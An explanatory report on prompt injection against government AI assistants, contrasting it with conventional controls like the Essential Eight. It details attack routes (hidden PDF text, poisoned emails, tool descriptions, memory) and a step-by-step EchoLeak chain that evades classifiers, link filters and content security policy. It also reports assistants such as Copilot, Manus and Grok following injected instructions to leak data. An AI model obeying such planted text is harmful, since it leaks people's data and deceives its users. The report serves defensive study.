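# Security controls for language-model assistants in government, and the problem of prompt injection

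## What a government AI assistant is made of, and what conventional security controls do

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on text that produces its output by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or part of a word. Government agencies now give their staff assistants built on these models. Staff use them to summarise correspondence, draft briefs and contracts, search files and write code, and some assistants can also send messages or update records. "Assistant" here means the whole deployed system: the model, its developers' standing instructions, the data it can search, the functions it can call and the interface staff type into. Agencies protect this system largely with the controls they already use on their other computers, such as patching, limits on which programs may run, restricted privileges and logging.

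Government use of AI has grown quickly, though the most quoted figure does not show how many employees use it. In the summer of 2025 the National Association of State Chief Information Officers (NASCIO) asked the chief information officers (CIOs) of US states and territories whether employees in their own organisations used generative AI tools in their daily work. In NASCIO's *The 2025 State CIO Survey* (2025), 82 percent of the 51 respondents said yes, up from 53 percent a year earlier. Because this is a share of CIOs, a state where a few technicians use a chatbot counts the same as one where everybody does. A CIO's organisation is also only the state's IT office, so the figure does not cover other agencies, such as welfare offices. NASCIO (2026) later restated the figure as 82 percent of employees, which the survey had not measured. The yes answers may also include tools that staff used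 without permission, since NASCIO attributed the result partly to how easy the technology is to access, "sanctioned or otherwise". Pilot projects were under way in 90 percent of the states, and 25 percent had dedicated funding. Gallup also found that US federal and state workers had taken up AI rapidly over two years but still trailed the leading private industries.

### The path of a request

Suppose a caseworker in a benefits agency receives a letter from a claimant and asks the assistant to summarise it and check whether the claimant has sent the payslips the agency wanted. Australia's Department of Veterans' Affairs planned to trial a similar tool, a "Claims Document Reader", in February 2026, with trained staff still deciding the claims. The trial is listed on the APS AI Tracker's *Department of Veterans' Affairs* page, which uses an AI model to summarise changes to the department's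 published AI statement.

Before the caseworker types anything, the assistant has a system prompt, the developers' standing instructions on matters such as tone, format and topics to avoid. Ordinary software, separate from the model, puts the caseworker's request after the system prompt in one stretch of text and adds the words of the letter, extracted from a PDF or a scan. The software may also search the agency's documents for passages that match the request and paste in the best matches, a step called retrieval. The result is the context window, all the text the model reads at once.

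The model then produces its output token by token. The output is either an answer for the caseworker or a tool call. A tool is a function the assistant can use, such as searching files, sending email or running code, and a tool call is text in an agreed format that names the function and supplies the details it needs. The model only writes the call, and the software around it detects the call in the output, runs the function and adds the result to the context window. In the example, the model might output a call to search the case file for payslips. The software runs the search and adds the two emails it finds to the context window, and the model runs again on everything there. This cycle repeats until the model outputs an answer instead of a call, and the interface displays that answer to the caseworker.

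A sentence that enters the context window early usually stays there through every later step, and can affect tool calls that nobody anticipated when it arrived. This is why it matters who can write each piece of the text.

| Text in the context window | Who can write it |
|---|---|
| System prompt | Developers at the agency or its vendor |
| User request | The member of staff who has logged in |
| The letter | The claimant, or anyone who writes to the agency in a claimant's name |
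| Retrieved documents | Colleagues, and every outsider whose emails and attachments the agency keeps |
| Tool output | Depends on the tool: a calculator returns a number, a mailbox search returns other people's words, a web search returns whatever a site's owner has published |
| The model's earlier output | The model, working from all of the above |

The agency has hired, contracted or at least identified the people who write the system prompt and the request. It has no comparable control over a claimant or the owner of a website, but it cannot refuse their text, because reading letters from strangers is a large part of a benefits agency's work.

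### Three kinds of deployment

How much harm a bad output can do depends on what the assistant can reach. A chat tool that sees only what staff paste or upload reaches very little. Australia's Department of Finance operates GovAI, a service for the whole federal government. iTnews' *Fed gov boosts GovAI with models from Google, Nvidia and more* reports that GovAI's chat tool was in a beta trial with public servants. All the models behind the chat tool must run in Australia. Finance also offers models through a programming interface to agencies that want to build their own assistants. Those agencies are responsible for the safeguards, and they must build and secure the system prompt, retrieval and tools themselves.

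The Australian Attorney-General's Department goes further, allowing material classified up to "protected" in Microsoft's Copilot Chat and Google's NotebookLM, which it runs in cloud space under its own control (iTnews, *Attorney-General's Dept backs Copilot Chat, Google NotebookLM*). Its earlier experiments permitted only public information, and staff lost interest because they could not use the tools on their actual work. A chat-only tool receives an outsider's text only when staff supply it, and it produces only an answer on a screen. With web search switched on, the tool also reads pages that nobody at the agency has chosen or seen.

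An assistant that searches the agency's mail and files has access to much more information. In the UK Government's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment*, 20,000 government employees had licences for such an assistant from 30 September to 31 December 2024. It searches with the access rights of the person asking. According to the trial's findings, this can expose an existing problem with staff having access to files they should never have been able to open. A misfiled personnel record that once sat unnoticed in a shared folder can now come up in response to a loosely worded question. Most of the organisations in the trial kept the assistant off the internet and used only internal data. That is a sensible precaution, but outsiders write much of what is in an inbox, which counts as internal data.

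Rules about sensitive data can push work towards the assistants with more access to an agency's systems. IDM's *FOI Reveals Finance AI Recordkeeping Rules* summarises the Department of Finance's guidance for its own staff, from versions dated March and April 2026. The guidance bars personal and protected information from public chatbots, from Copilot Chat and from the "web mode" of the fully licensed Copilot. Such information may go only into the full licence's "work mode", which runs inside the department's own systems, and only for a registered use. This is a sound way to stop confidential data leaking out. But the claimant's letter, which is the text in the example that a stranger wrote, is full of personal information, so under rules like these it would have to go to the assistant with the closest access to the agency's own records.

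An agent is an assistant that chooses and carries out several steps with tools without a person directing each one. Given the same letter, an agent could look up the case, email the claimant's employer about a missing payslip and change the payment record before the caseworker looked at the screen again. Governments are at an early stage with agents. NASCIO's 2025 survey described states as "starting to consider" agentic AI, and in 2026 Government Technology reported that eight states had some agentic tools in production. Vendors use "agentic" loosely, so the count is a poor guide to what those tools can do unattended.

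Agencies often respond to concerns about agents by saying that humans control the decisions. According to iTnews, Antony Spence, who is in charge of IT support at the Attorney-General's Department, told a conference that the department has no automated decision-making and issues no final version straight from an AI tool. Such a rule covers the end of the process, but not the searches an agent runs or the emails it sends before then.

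### The Essential Eight

Spence also described the department's rules for staff as "policy guardrails" rather than technical ones. For technical protection, an agency mostly relies on its general security baseline. In Australia that baseline is the Essential Eight. The Australian Signals Directorate (2017), the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, designed these eight strategies to protect internet-connected IT networks. According to iTnews' *ASD's Essential Eight replacement moves away from maturity ladder*, they grew out of four mandatory controls from 2012, and the directorate has begun to replace them with a framework named ASD Essentials, but government bodies will be assessed against both next year.

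The Australian Signals Directorate's *Strategies to mitigate cybersecurity incidents* briefly defines each strategy. Companion guidance (Australian Signals Directorate, 2010), last updated in 2017, explains the attacks the strategies are meant to counter.

| Strategy | What it requires | The attack it was meant to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Application control | Only approved programs, scripts and installers can run | A user opens malware from an email, a website or a USB drive |
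| Patch applications | Fix flaws in browsers, office software and PDF viewers, the most dangerous within 48 hours | A malicious file or web page exploits a flaw to run code |
| Restrict Microsoft Office macros | Block macros (small programs inside documents) that come from the internet, and allow only vetted ones | A document carries code past email filters and application control |
| User application hardening | Turn off risky features that staff do not need, and block web advertisements | Malicious content abuses a legitimate feature, or a flaw that has no patch yet |
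| Restrict administrative privileges | Give administrator rights only where duties require them, and never use those accounts for email or browsing | Malware acquires the powers of the user who opened it |
| Patch operating systems | Fix flaws in computers and network devices, the most dangerous within 48 hours | An intruder exploits a flaw to gain higher privileges |
| Multi-factor authentication | Demand a second proof of identity for remote access, privileged actions and important data | An intruder logs in with a stolen passphrase |
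| Regular backups | Keep disconnected copies for at least three months and test that they restore | Ransomware encrypts the agency's data, or an intruder destroys it |

Most countries' government baselines contain equivalents of these strategies. The Australian Signals Directorate rates all eight "essential" and considers them effective enough against targeted intrusions and ransomware to be a baseline for every organisation. It also says that no set of strategies is guaranteed to prevent every incident.

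### The assumption behind the eight strategies

The Australian Signals Directorate had in mind a targeted intrusion with three stages. First, an adversary emails a member of staff a malicious link or attachment, and malware runs on that person's computer. The adversary then moves through the network, using stolen credentials or exploiting flaws in other machines, until they find valuable data. The final stage is exfiltration, the unauthorised movement of data out of the system, often as an encrypted archive sent over a connection the firewall allows. Seven of the eight strategies interrupt this sequence by stopping the adversary from running unapproved code, obtaining a usable credential or exploiting an unpatched flaw. The eighth, backups, helps only when data is lost or corrupted, but it works whatever the cause.

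The shared assumption is therefore that harm arrives by one of those three routes. Approved, up-to-date software counts as safe when it runs under the account of someone who has properly logged in. The same assumption underlies the guidance's advice to restrict privileges for "users (and therefore malware running on the user's behalf)", which allows for only two possibilities, a member of staff doing a job or hostile code using that person's account.

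The agency knew of attacks that the eight strategies were poorly suited to stop. A malicious insider already has an account and needs no malware. Against insiders the agency recommends measures such as vetting staff and monitoring outbound email, neither of which is among the eight. The strategies are even less suited to business email compromise, a fraud in which someone writes to a finance officer, perhaps posing as the chief executive, and asks for a payment or a change of bank details. Sometimes the fraudster has broken into a real mailbox, and there the eight strategies help. When the fraudster relies only on a convincing email, without exploiting a flaw or a stolen password, the defences are blocking forged sender addresses, training staff and having them telephone the supposed requester. Conventional security therefore had experience of attacks that consisted only of words, but it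 treated them as attacks on people and left much of the defence to people's judgement and office procedure.

In the benefits agency, the assistant is an approved program with current software, and the caseworker has logged in with a second factor. The letter contains no macros or malware, but its text goes into the same context window as the developers' instructions and can influence the model's output, including its tool calls. A prompt injection is an attack in which the model follows an attacker's text as if it were an instruction from the developer or user. According to iTnews' *ASD to retire Essential Eight cyber security framework within next two years*, Chris Horlyck, who heads cyber security resilience at the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre, considers this threat different enough from those that conventional controls address to need separate treatment. The Essential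 Eight strategies remain in force in the meantime, and agencies are connecting assistants to their mail and files. Does the strategies' assumption about code, credentials and flaws still hold for a system that anyone's text can steer?

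## How text in a document or tool output takes control of an assistant

A model receives its whole context window as a single sequence of tokens, and nothing in the way it predicts the next token separates commands to carry out from material to work on. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), concludes in the December 2025 post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that current models "simply do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data".

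Developers try to mark the boundaries with special tokens that show whether each part of the context window is the system prompt, the user's request, a tool's output or the model's own earlier reasoning, and they train the model to give some of these roles more authority than others. But the markers are tokens in the same stream as the text they label, and the model takes account of them only because it has learned to. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) examines how this approach fails. A model might recognise a web page as tool output and follow an instruction in it anyway, or it might treat part of the page as though the user had written it. In the paper's experiments, the degree to which a model confused roles predicted whether an attack would succeed, both for the paper's own test attack and for standard injections against agents. An attacker can therefore make an attack much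 more likely to succeed just by writing text that the model mistakes for the user's.

### The comparison with SQL injection

Security specialists often compare prompt injection with SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly 30 years old. SQL is a language programs use to send commands to a database. Suppose a benefits website asks for a surname, and its program pastes whatever the visitor types into an SQL command. A visitor who types certain punctuation can end the surname early and add another command, which the database will run. This one flaw can let an attacker copy or alter the whole database.

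Programmers can prevent SQL injection completely by using parameterised queries. The program sends the database a command with a gap in it and supplies the surname separately. The database parses the command before filling the gap, so it treats anything in the gap as a surname, even if it looks like SQL. This works because the database engine handles commands and values differently, and the fault was in the program that mixed them together.

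An LLM does not reliably separate the text of a document from its instructions. David C considers the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because it leads developers to expect an equivalent fix, and he prefers to call an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. Programmers can normally fix one by making it check who is behind each request. An LLM cannot reliably make that check because its output depends on all the text it receives, whoever wrote it. David C advises assuming that some injections will succeed and limiting what they can do. If an agency cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests, the task may not suit an LLM.

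David C's argument has a gap, because the lack of a built-in boundary does not prove that a model cannot learn one. LLMs tell French from Spanish very well, though nobody builds in a rule for it. He accepts that marking outside text as data and training the model can make injection harder, and he claims only "a good chance" that no proper fix will ever arrive. There is some evidence that models resist injection. Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, collected injections from real web pages and ran 5,200 controlled experiments on 13 models. The highest compliance rate was 8 percent, among smaller models that received the page as plain text, and compliance fell when the input preserved the page's structure.

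But most of those injections came from a few recurring templates, and an attacker with a particular target can reword and try again. If each letter independently has a 1 percent chance of success, someone who sends a hundred letters has about a 63 percent chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts give an attacker no such advantage against a parameterised query.

Better training would also leave unsolved a problem that SQL never had. A surname should never change the command that looks it up, but a letter has to affect its own summary. The letter may also contain legitimate requests that the caseworker wants to know about, such as to write to a new address or to treat the claim as urgent. The model must therefore let the letter affect its output in some ways and not in others, depending on what the caseworker would accept.

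System design is a stronger defence than training. Ordinary software outside the model can block a tool call whatever the model outputs, and for the actions it covers, such a rule can be as reliable as a parameterised query. David C recommends these deterministic safeguards, so he is more pessimistic about the model than about the whole assistant. But these safeguards cannot guarantee that a summary is accurate. Google sells assistants and would gain from declaring prompt injection solved, yet its security engineer Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that it is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on".

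### The ways in

The simplest way to take control of an assistant is to type instructions into it, which is called direct prompt injection. People used this method to obtain the hidden instructions of Microsoft's New Bing search engine, according to The Record. It is the lesser worry for an internal government tool, because the user has logged in and the assistant should reach only what that user could open anyway. The larger problem is indirect prompt injection, in which someone who never uses the assistant plants text that it will read.

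Email is the easiest place to plant malicious instructions, since anybody who knows or guesses an address can send a message. If the assistant searches the mailbox, the recipient does not have to open or even notice the message. The assistant retrieves it when it seems relevant to a question, perhaps weeks later.

An uploaded document can contain text that the person uploading it has never seen. Sagin's *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, written for fellow Brazilian lawyers, explains that most assistants read a PDF through software that extracts the characters stored in the file. The software largely ignores their colour, size and position, so white text on a white page comes out like any other text. Optical character recognition (OCR), which works from a picture of the page, would miss it, but most systems use direct extraction when a file already contains text. Instructions can also be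 hidden in file metadata, comments, invisible layers and images that go through OCR, among other places, according to *Nota Técnica N. 2635739* (2026) from Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees the administration of the country's courts.

Web pages can hide even more text from readers. About 70 percent of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found were in parts of a page that a browser does not display. Attackers can also disguise the words. In August 2026 SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) described a demonstration against Grok, xAI's assistant, by Rony Utevsky of the security firm Adversa. Utevsky put encrypted instructions on a web page so that filters scanning static text would not recognise them. When a user asked for a summary of the page, Grok decrypted the instructions, followed them and sent the user's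 personal data to an outside address.

An outsider may have written a shared file or calendar entry that looks like internal material. In an attack named GeminiJack, researchers placed instructions in sources such as Google Docs and calendar entries. When a search in Google's enterprise assistant retrieved one of these, the instructions caused the assistant to send data to an outside server. Google responded by separating two products, Vertex AI Search and Gemini Enterprise, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use*, which summarises a report by the Center for Internet Security (CIS), a US non-profit. Separating the products changed the architecture, which is a much bigger job than correcting a filter.

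Much of this text reaches an agent as tool output. The user, who may have asked about something else, has no reason to inspect it. Even a record from the agency's own database can contain text written by an outsider, such as a claimant filling in an online form.

Tools can bring in instructions before anyone uses them. Each tool comes with a short description of what it does and when to use it, and the software puts that description in the context window so the model can choose between tools. If an outside company supplies the tool, that company writes the description and can change it in an update. Gavish therefore counts tools, as well as data, among the places where an attacker can inject instructions. Something similar happened in July 2025, when an update to Amazon's Q extension for the programming editor Visual Studio Code included a prompt instructing the agent to delete files, shut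 down servers and remove cloud data. Help Net Security reports that Amazon's cloud division issued a patch two days later.

Stored memory is the slowest route for an injected instruction. Some assistants keep notes between sessions, such as a user's preferences or facts about a case, and load them into later context windows. If an injected instruction gets into those notes, it comes back in sessions where nobody has opened the original document. It then looks like the assistant's own record, with nothing to show that an outsider wrote it.

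### From an instruction to harm

A false summary is the attack with the fewest requirements. The attacker needs a reader who relies on the answer, but no tool or connection to the outside world. *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026), by CIJMG, the intelligence centre of the courts in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais, gives the example of a party who hides an instruction to leave out the other side's arguments and mark the case as extremely urgent. CNJ explains why this is hard to catch. Software can search an output for passwords or confidential case numbers because somebody can specify those in advance, but a summary that omits one argument contains nothing forbidden and can look neutral.

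Leaks often occur through ordinary web addresses, which can contain extra text after the name of the site. The site's owner can record every address requested. If an injected instruction causes the assistant to write a link to the attacker's site with a claimant's bank details in the address, clicking the link sends the details to the attacker. An image can leak the details without a click, because a browser normally requests images as soon as it displays the page.

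If the assistant has tools, the attacker may not need a link. David C tells designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that the security company Salt Labs tested this kind of attack on Manus, a commercial agent. Manus recognised a plain injection in an email as malicious, stopped, and told the user. The researchers then disguised a harmless piece of code in an unusual format. Manus decoded it, ran it on a server, and warned the user afterwards. The flaw has since been patched, but a late warning would be of little use if the agent had already made a payment.

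An injected instruction can also outlast the session and spread. In the Morris II demonstration, researchers sent an email whose text was saved in an AI email assistant's database. When the assistant later drew on that database to write new emails, it copied the malicious prompt into them along with sensitive information, and each recipient with a similar assistant became a new source of the prompt. Deleting the original email would not clean the assistants' databases. CIS warns that poisoned databases can also affect other users' sessions and other applications that use them.

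The software developer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three conditions that together expose a system to data leaks. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, he lists them as access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. Removing any one prevents this kind of leak. A benefits agency can hardly do without private data or letters from strangers, so the ability to send data out is usually the easiest to remove. The rule covers only leaks. An attacker can cause a false summary without private data or a way to send data out, and a harmful payment requires only the attacker's text and a payment tool.

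### The claimant's letter, step by step

Suppose the claimant has never sent the payslips, but adds a paragraph to the letter in white type, instructing any AI system that processes the letter to report that the payslips have arrived and are in order.

1. The caseworker opens the PDF and sees an ordinary letter with a blank space near the end.
2. The software extracts the characters and discards their colour. The white paragraph is now as legible as the rest.
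3. The software adds the letter to the context window, which now contains a request to check for payslips and, further down, a direction on how to answer it.
4. The model produces its output. It may ignore the paragraph, or it may mention it, which would alert the caseworker. It may also follow it, and then the summary lists the payslips as received.
5. The caseworker compares the summary with the visible letter and finds no contradiction. Only somebody who looks for the payslips themselves will discover that they are missing.

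The assumption behind the Essential Eight therefore fails here, because the summary is wrong without any unapproved code, stolen credential or unpatched flaw.

A more ambitious writer could use the white paragraph to ask for other people's records. How far that gets depends on the deployment.

| Deployment | Private data within reach | Possible way out | Worst plausible result |
|---|---|---|---|
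| Chat tool that sees only the uploaded letter | The letter and anything else in the conversation | A link or image in the answer | A false summary, with little to steal |
| Assistant that searches mail and files | Whatever the caseworker can open | A link or image in the answer | A false summary, or a leak of other claimants' details |
| Agent with email and payment tools | Whatever the caseworker can open | An email, a link or an image | A leak, or a changed payment record |

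If the agency stopped its search assistant from displaying outside links and images, it would close the exit in the second row, but the summary would still list the payslips as received.

### EchoLeak

The best-documented leak of this kind involved Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in the UK government's trial. In January 2025 Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, reported to Microsoft that an outsider could steal data from Copilot with a single email, even if the recipient never opened it or clicked on anything. Aim Labs called the attack EchoLeak, and its official vulnerability number is CVE-2025-32711. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how the team got past one safeguard after another.

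Copilot first had to retrieve the email. The researchers could not know what the user would ask, so they wrote one long email with sections on many everyday office subjects and repeated the instructions in each section. A question about staff leave, for example, could then bring the email into the context window alongside the organisation's own documents.

Before that, the email had to pass a classifier, a program trained to recognise injections and keep them from the model. The researchers addressed their instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI or Copilot, so the classifier did not distinguish the message from ordinary office correspondence, which often contains instructions.

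Next, the model had to follow the email's instruction to pick out the most sensitive information in its context and put it in a web address. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", because text from outside the organisation caused the model to use data from inside it. Ravia compares it to an unprivileged program using a privileged one to reach files on its behalf, which is another example of the confused deputy. Copilot had no safeguard against this step. Its permissions controlled which files the employee could open, and the employee was entitled to open all of them.

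As a safeguard, Copilot removed outgoing links from its answers before the user saw them. But it looked only for links written in the most common form of Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text. It left in place links with the address on a separate line, which Markdown also allows. At this point, the attack worked if the user clicked the link.

To avoid needing a click, the researchers replaced the link with an image, written in the same alternative form, which the browser would try to load automatically. The page's content security policy lists the sites from which the browser may load material. The attacker's server was not on the list, but several Microsoft services were, and some of these fetch outside pages on request. A SharePoint service worked only if the user had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site, but a Microsoft Teams service had no such requirement. The browser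 requested the image from Teams, which passed the request and the stolen data to the attacker's server.

Copilot also normally cites its sources, which might have led the user back to the strange email. The researchers included an instruction, phrased as a compliance rule, never to refer to the email, and Copilot did not cite it.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Microsoft began repairs in the spring and installed the full fix on its own servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure on 11 June, and that Copilot now removes the alternative links and embedded images from incoming outside content. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw and that customers did not need to do anything, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Aim Security rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 on the standard scale. Ravia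 believes that no setting available to a customer's administrators could have prevented the attack, in which case a government department using Copilot could only wait for Microsoft to fix the flaw.

Ravia's claim that this was the first practical attack on an LLM application deserves some caution, because Aim Security sells protection against such attacks. Willison describes EchoLeak as an extended variant of thefts already seen in a dozen products. It was new in that the victim did not have to do anything unusual. The repairs that Reddy and Gujral describe blocked particular links and images but left the model as likely as before to follow instructions in an outsider's text. In August 2026, SC Media's report on Grok mentioned another attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, in which a secret input caused the assistant to reveal a password.

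### Hidden instructions in court filings

The people who have tried injection on official readers so far have been less skilled. On 12 May 2026 a labour court in Parauapebas, in the Brazilian state of Pará, jointly fined lawyers who had used white text in a petition to instruct any AI to contest it superficially and not to challenge its documents. Contesting a petition is the opponent's job, so the wording seems to suit the opponent's software better than the judge's. *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection* (Smith, 2026) likewise suggests that the opposing solicitor is the reader most likely to put a party's document through AI.

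The instruction had no effect, since the defendant never responded to the claim. The judge held that the offence was complete once the text was in the filed document, and set the fine at 10 percent of the value of the claim, about R$84,250. Accounts differ on who found the text. The regional labour court that developed Galileu, the AI tool used, says in an article reproduced as AI Incident Database's *Galileo* (2026) that the tool detected the passage, blocked it from being processed and alerted the user, and that the judge then checked it. Sagin credits the judge with noticing oddities in the document and changing the colour of the type. Sagin also doubts that Brazilian court systems generally filter such text. The regional court has an interest in its own tool's success, but the injection did not work in either account.

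A month later, Rondônia's state bar association suspended a lawyer while it investigated alleged hidden commands in another petition, as Rondônia Dinâmica's *OAB RO afasta cautelamente advogado investigado por uso de prompt injection* (2026) reported. CNJ issued its technical note to all the courts it oversees that same month.

The Connecticut Superior Court decided Elliott v New York Bariatric Group on 6 August 2026. A plaintiff without a lawyer had filed documents with tiny white text that told any AI system to agree with him and to treat a clerk's earlier ruling as a mistake. Bush and Gray (2026), in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, report that the judge noticed unusual white space while going through the file on paper. They believe the decision is the first in the US to punish an injection aimed at a court.

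*Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) reports that the plaintiff hid another message in a filing on the morning of the hearing, after the court had warned him. He said that he had been auditing the court's AI systems because one-word orders of "denied" made him doubt that anybody read his filings, and that the later messages were a joke. The judge did not believe him. The court does not use AI to review filings, so the text had no effect, but the judge punished the attempt and required him to file on paper from then on. The judge also warned that "any incoming document becomes a potential vector to corrupt output", a risk that applies equally to a benefits office.

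These cases were discovered because the text was crude, so we cannot tell from them how many better-hidden instructions went unnoticed. They show that people with a stake in an official decision will try to hide instructions even if they have no particular technical skill.

### Attacks in use in 2026

EchoLeak, GeminiJack, Morris II and the attacks on Manus and Grok were demonstrations by researchers. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first case of an injection "weaponized" to steal data from an assistant in production, but they also report that there was no evidence of anyone using it outside the research. A demonstration proves that an attack is possible on a real product, but not that outsiders are attempting it. The public web is the easiest place to look for evidence of such attempts.

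Google researchers searched Common Crawl, a monthly archive of two to three billion web pages, for well-known injection phrases. Most matches were articles about prompt injection, so the researchers used the Gemini model to sort the results and checked what remained by hand. The real injections were mostly pranks, attempts to promote a business, guidance for AI summaries and efforts to keep AI agents away. A few aimed to steal data or delete files, but these were mostly crude and showed little sign of the techniques that researchers had published in 2025. The malicious category grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. The search could miss injections with unusual wording, and it excluded most social media and all email.

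Khodayari and colleagues found a similar mixture in a separate survey of 1.2 billion web addresses. They confirmed about 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages, or roughly one page for every 100,000 addresses. Some targeted customer-support agents and hiring systems. An assistant that opens a random page is therefore very unlikely to encounter an injection, but this should not reassure an agency, because its claimants know where to send one.

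Google and the security company Forcepoint each published evidence of injections on live pages in the same week, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. By August, Underhill (2026) was reporting in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools to target AI agents this way.

In October 2026, the email security company Barracuda reported on a phishing email sent from a public-sector domain, which helped it past filters that judge a sender by reputation. The email had an attachment with a password, and opening it would lead to stolen credentials or malware. It also contained hidden instructions that could make an assistant describe the email as legitimate or urgent in its summary, so that a recipient who had overlooked the message might go back and open it. Barracuda also described an invoice email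 with a hidden instruction to add a false priority task to change a supplier's bank details. Finance officers already know this kind of payment fraud, but here the request comes from their own assistant. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*.

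## Patching, model updates and backups

Most of a government assistant is ordinary software that its suppliers can patch. A patch replaces faulty code so that an input that used to cause harm no longer does, and an administrator can confirm the repair by checking the version number. The model, however, consists of billions of numbers set by training, and nobody has found a faulty part that a vendor could replace to stop the model from following a stranger's instructions.

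| Layer | What a flaw there can allow | The repair |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system and servers | An intruder takes over the machine that runs the assistant | The agency or its cloud provider installs a patch |
| Web application that staff type into | One user reads another's conversations | The developer corrects the code |
| Connectors to mail, files and case records | The assistant opens files that the user has no right to see | The supplier corrects the code |
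| Libraries, such as the one that extracts text from PDFs | A malformed file runs code on the server | The developer moves to a corrected version |
| Browser and editor extensions | A web page or project file runs commands on the user's computer | The supplier publishes a new version |
| Model | Text in a letter changes the answer or causes a tool call | The vendor retrains the model, which lowers the chance of success without removing it |

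*CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026), a bulletin from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, describes a flaw in one of the patchable layers. Amazon Q, the company's coding assistant, relies on background programs called language servers. If a developer opened a malicious project folder and agreed to trust it, commands in the project's configuration files could run automatically. Version 1.65.0 of the language servers fixed the flaw, and an agency can check which of its computers have that version.

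Patching the benefits agency's PDF library would stop a malformed letter from running code on the server, but it would not affect the white paragraph, because the library is working correctly when it extracts those words.

### What a vendor's fix changes

When vendors announce fixes for prompt injection, they have usually closed one route to harm or retrained the model against attacks they already know about.

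AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) lists several repairs of the first kind. Security researchers had found that Amazon Q could run certain commands, including some for searching files, without asking the user. An attacker could exploit this to run code by planting text in a file. On 17 July 2025 AWS released an update that made Amazon Q ask for confirmation before running those commands. Another attack used commands that look up internet addresses, and put stolen data in the names being looked up. AWS added confirmation for those commands on 29 July. On 1 August it released a similar repair for Kiro, another of its coding tools. The bulletin mentions confirmation only for Kiro's "Supervised" mode, although the attack had also worked in "Autopilot" mode.

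These repairs are useful because ordinary software now stops and waits for a person before running the commands they cover, whatever the model outputs. But the model is as likely as before to output those commands, and the repairs cover only the dangerous commands that someone has thought of. Microsoft's server-side repair of EchoLeak had the same limitation.

Retraining is harder to judge from outside than a software patch. The vendor collects attacks that worked and trains the model to ignore them, which may also help against similar attacks. When a vendor announces that it has "fixed" an attack, the agency still doesn't know how much rewording would make the attack work again. The agency should ask whether the vendor blocked an action in software or only trained the model to ignore the attack.

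### The Amazon Q extension in July 2025

The malicious prompt in Amazon Q's extension for Visual Studio Code arrived through an update, the usual way to deliver patches. AWS develops the extension in a public source code repository, where outsiders can propose changes. Its build service, CodeBuild, could compile a proposed change automatically, before anyone had approved it. According to AWS (2025), an attacker used such a proposal to read the build environment's memory and extract an access token for the repository.

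The token had more permissions than it should have, so the attacker could change the source code as well as read it. *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code* (Johnivan, 2025) dates the malicious addition to 13 July. Nobody caught it before AWS released version 1.84.0 to the public on 17 July. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* reports that the attacker claimed to be exposing the company's AI "security theater".

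According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the prompt never ran because the added code contained a syntax error. AWS revoked and replaced the credentials, removed the code, withdrew version 1.84.0 and released version 1.85.0.

AWS announced on 23 July that the issue had not affected any end users. On 25 July, it revised the notice, acknowledging that the malicious code had shipped with the extension and was still present in existing installations, and telling customers to remove every copy of 1.84.0, including modified versions. An administrator who read only the first notice had less reason to look for old copies.

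Conventional security covers all the weaknesses that let the prompt in: a token with excessive permissions, automatic builds of strangers' code and a release that nobody checked properly. AWS also made conventional repairs, strengthening CodeBuild against memory reading and advising customers not to build untrusted proposals automatically. The payload was less familiar because it consisted of English instructions for an agent that could already delete files. These instructions came inside the extension's own code, so training a model to distrust outside documents would have helped little.

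AWS also released the first of its confirmation updates on 17 July, the same day as version 1.84.0. A customer who installed both promptly would have received a new safeguard and a malicious prompt. Waiting a week would have avoided the prompt but delayed the safeguard.

### Pressure to patch faster

In 2026, governments told agencies to patch faster. A mandatory Australian advisory warned that frontier AI is cutting the time between a flaw's discovery and its exploitation from days to hours, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. In April, the Australian Signals Directorate recommended a "daily patching mentality", in the words of Digital Policy Alert's *Cyber Security Centre adopted report on frontier models' impact on cyber security*.

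The Essential Eight already allowed only 48 hours to patch the most dangerous flaws. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks*, first published in July, extends that urgency to flaws of every severity in internet-facing services, because attackers can use AI to combine several minor ones into a serious attack. It recommends automatic patching where the risk of a faulty patch is acceptably low or the agency can easily reverse the patch. It also asks executives to tolerate more short outages and the occasional faulty patch.

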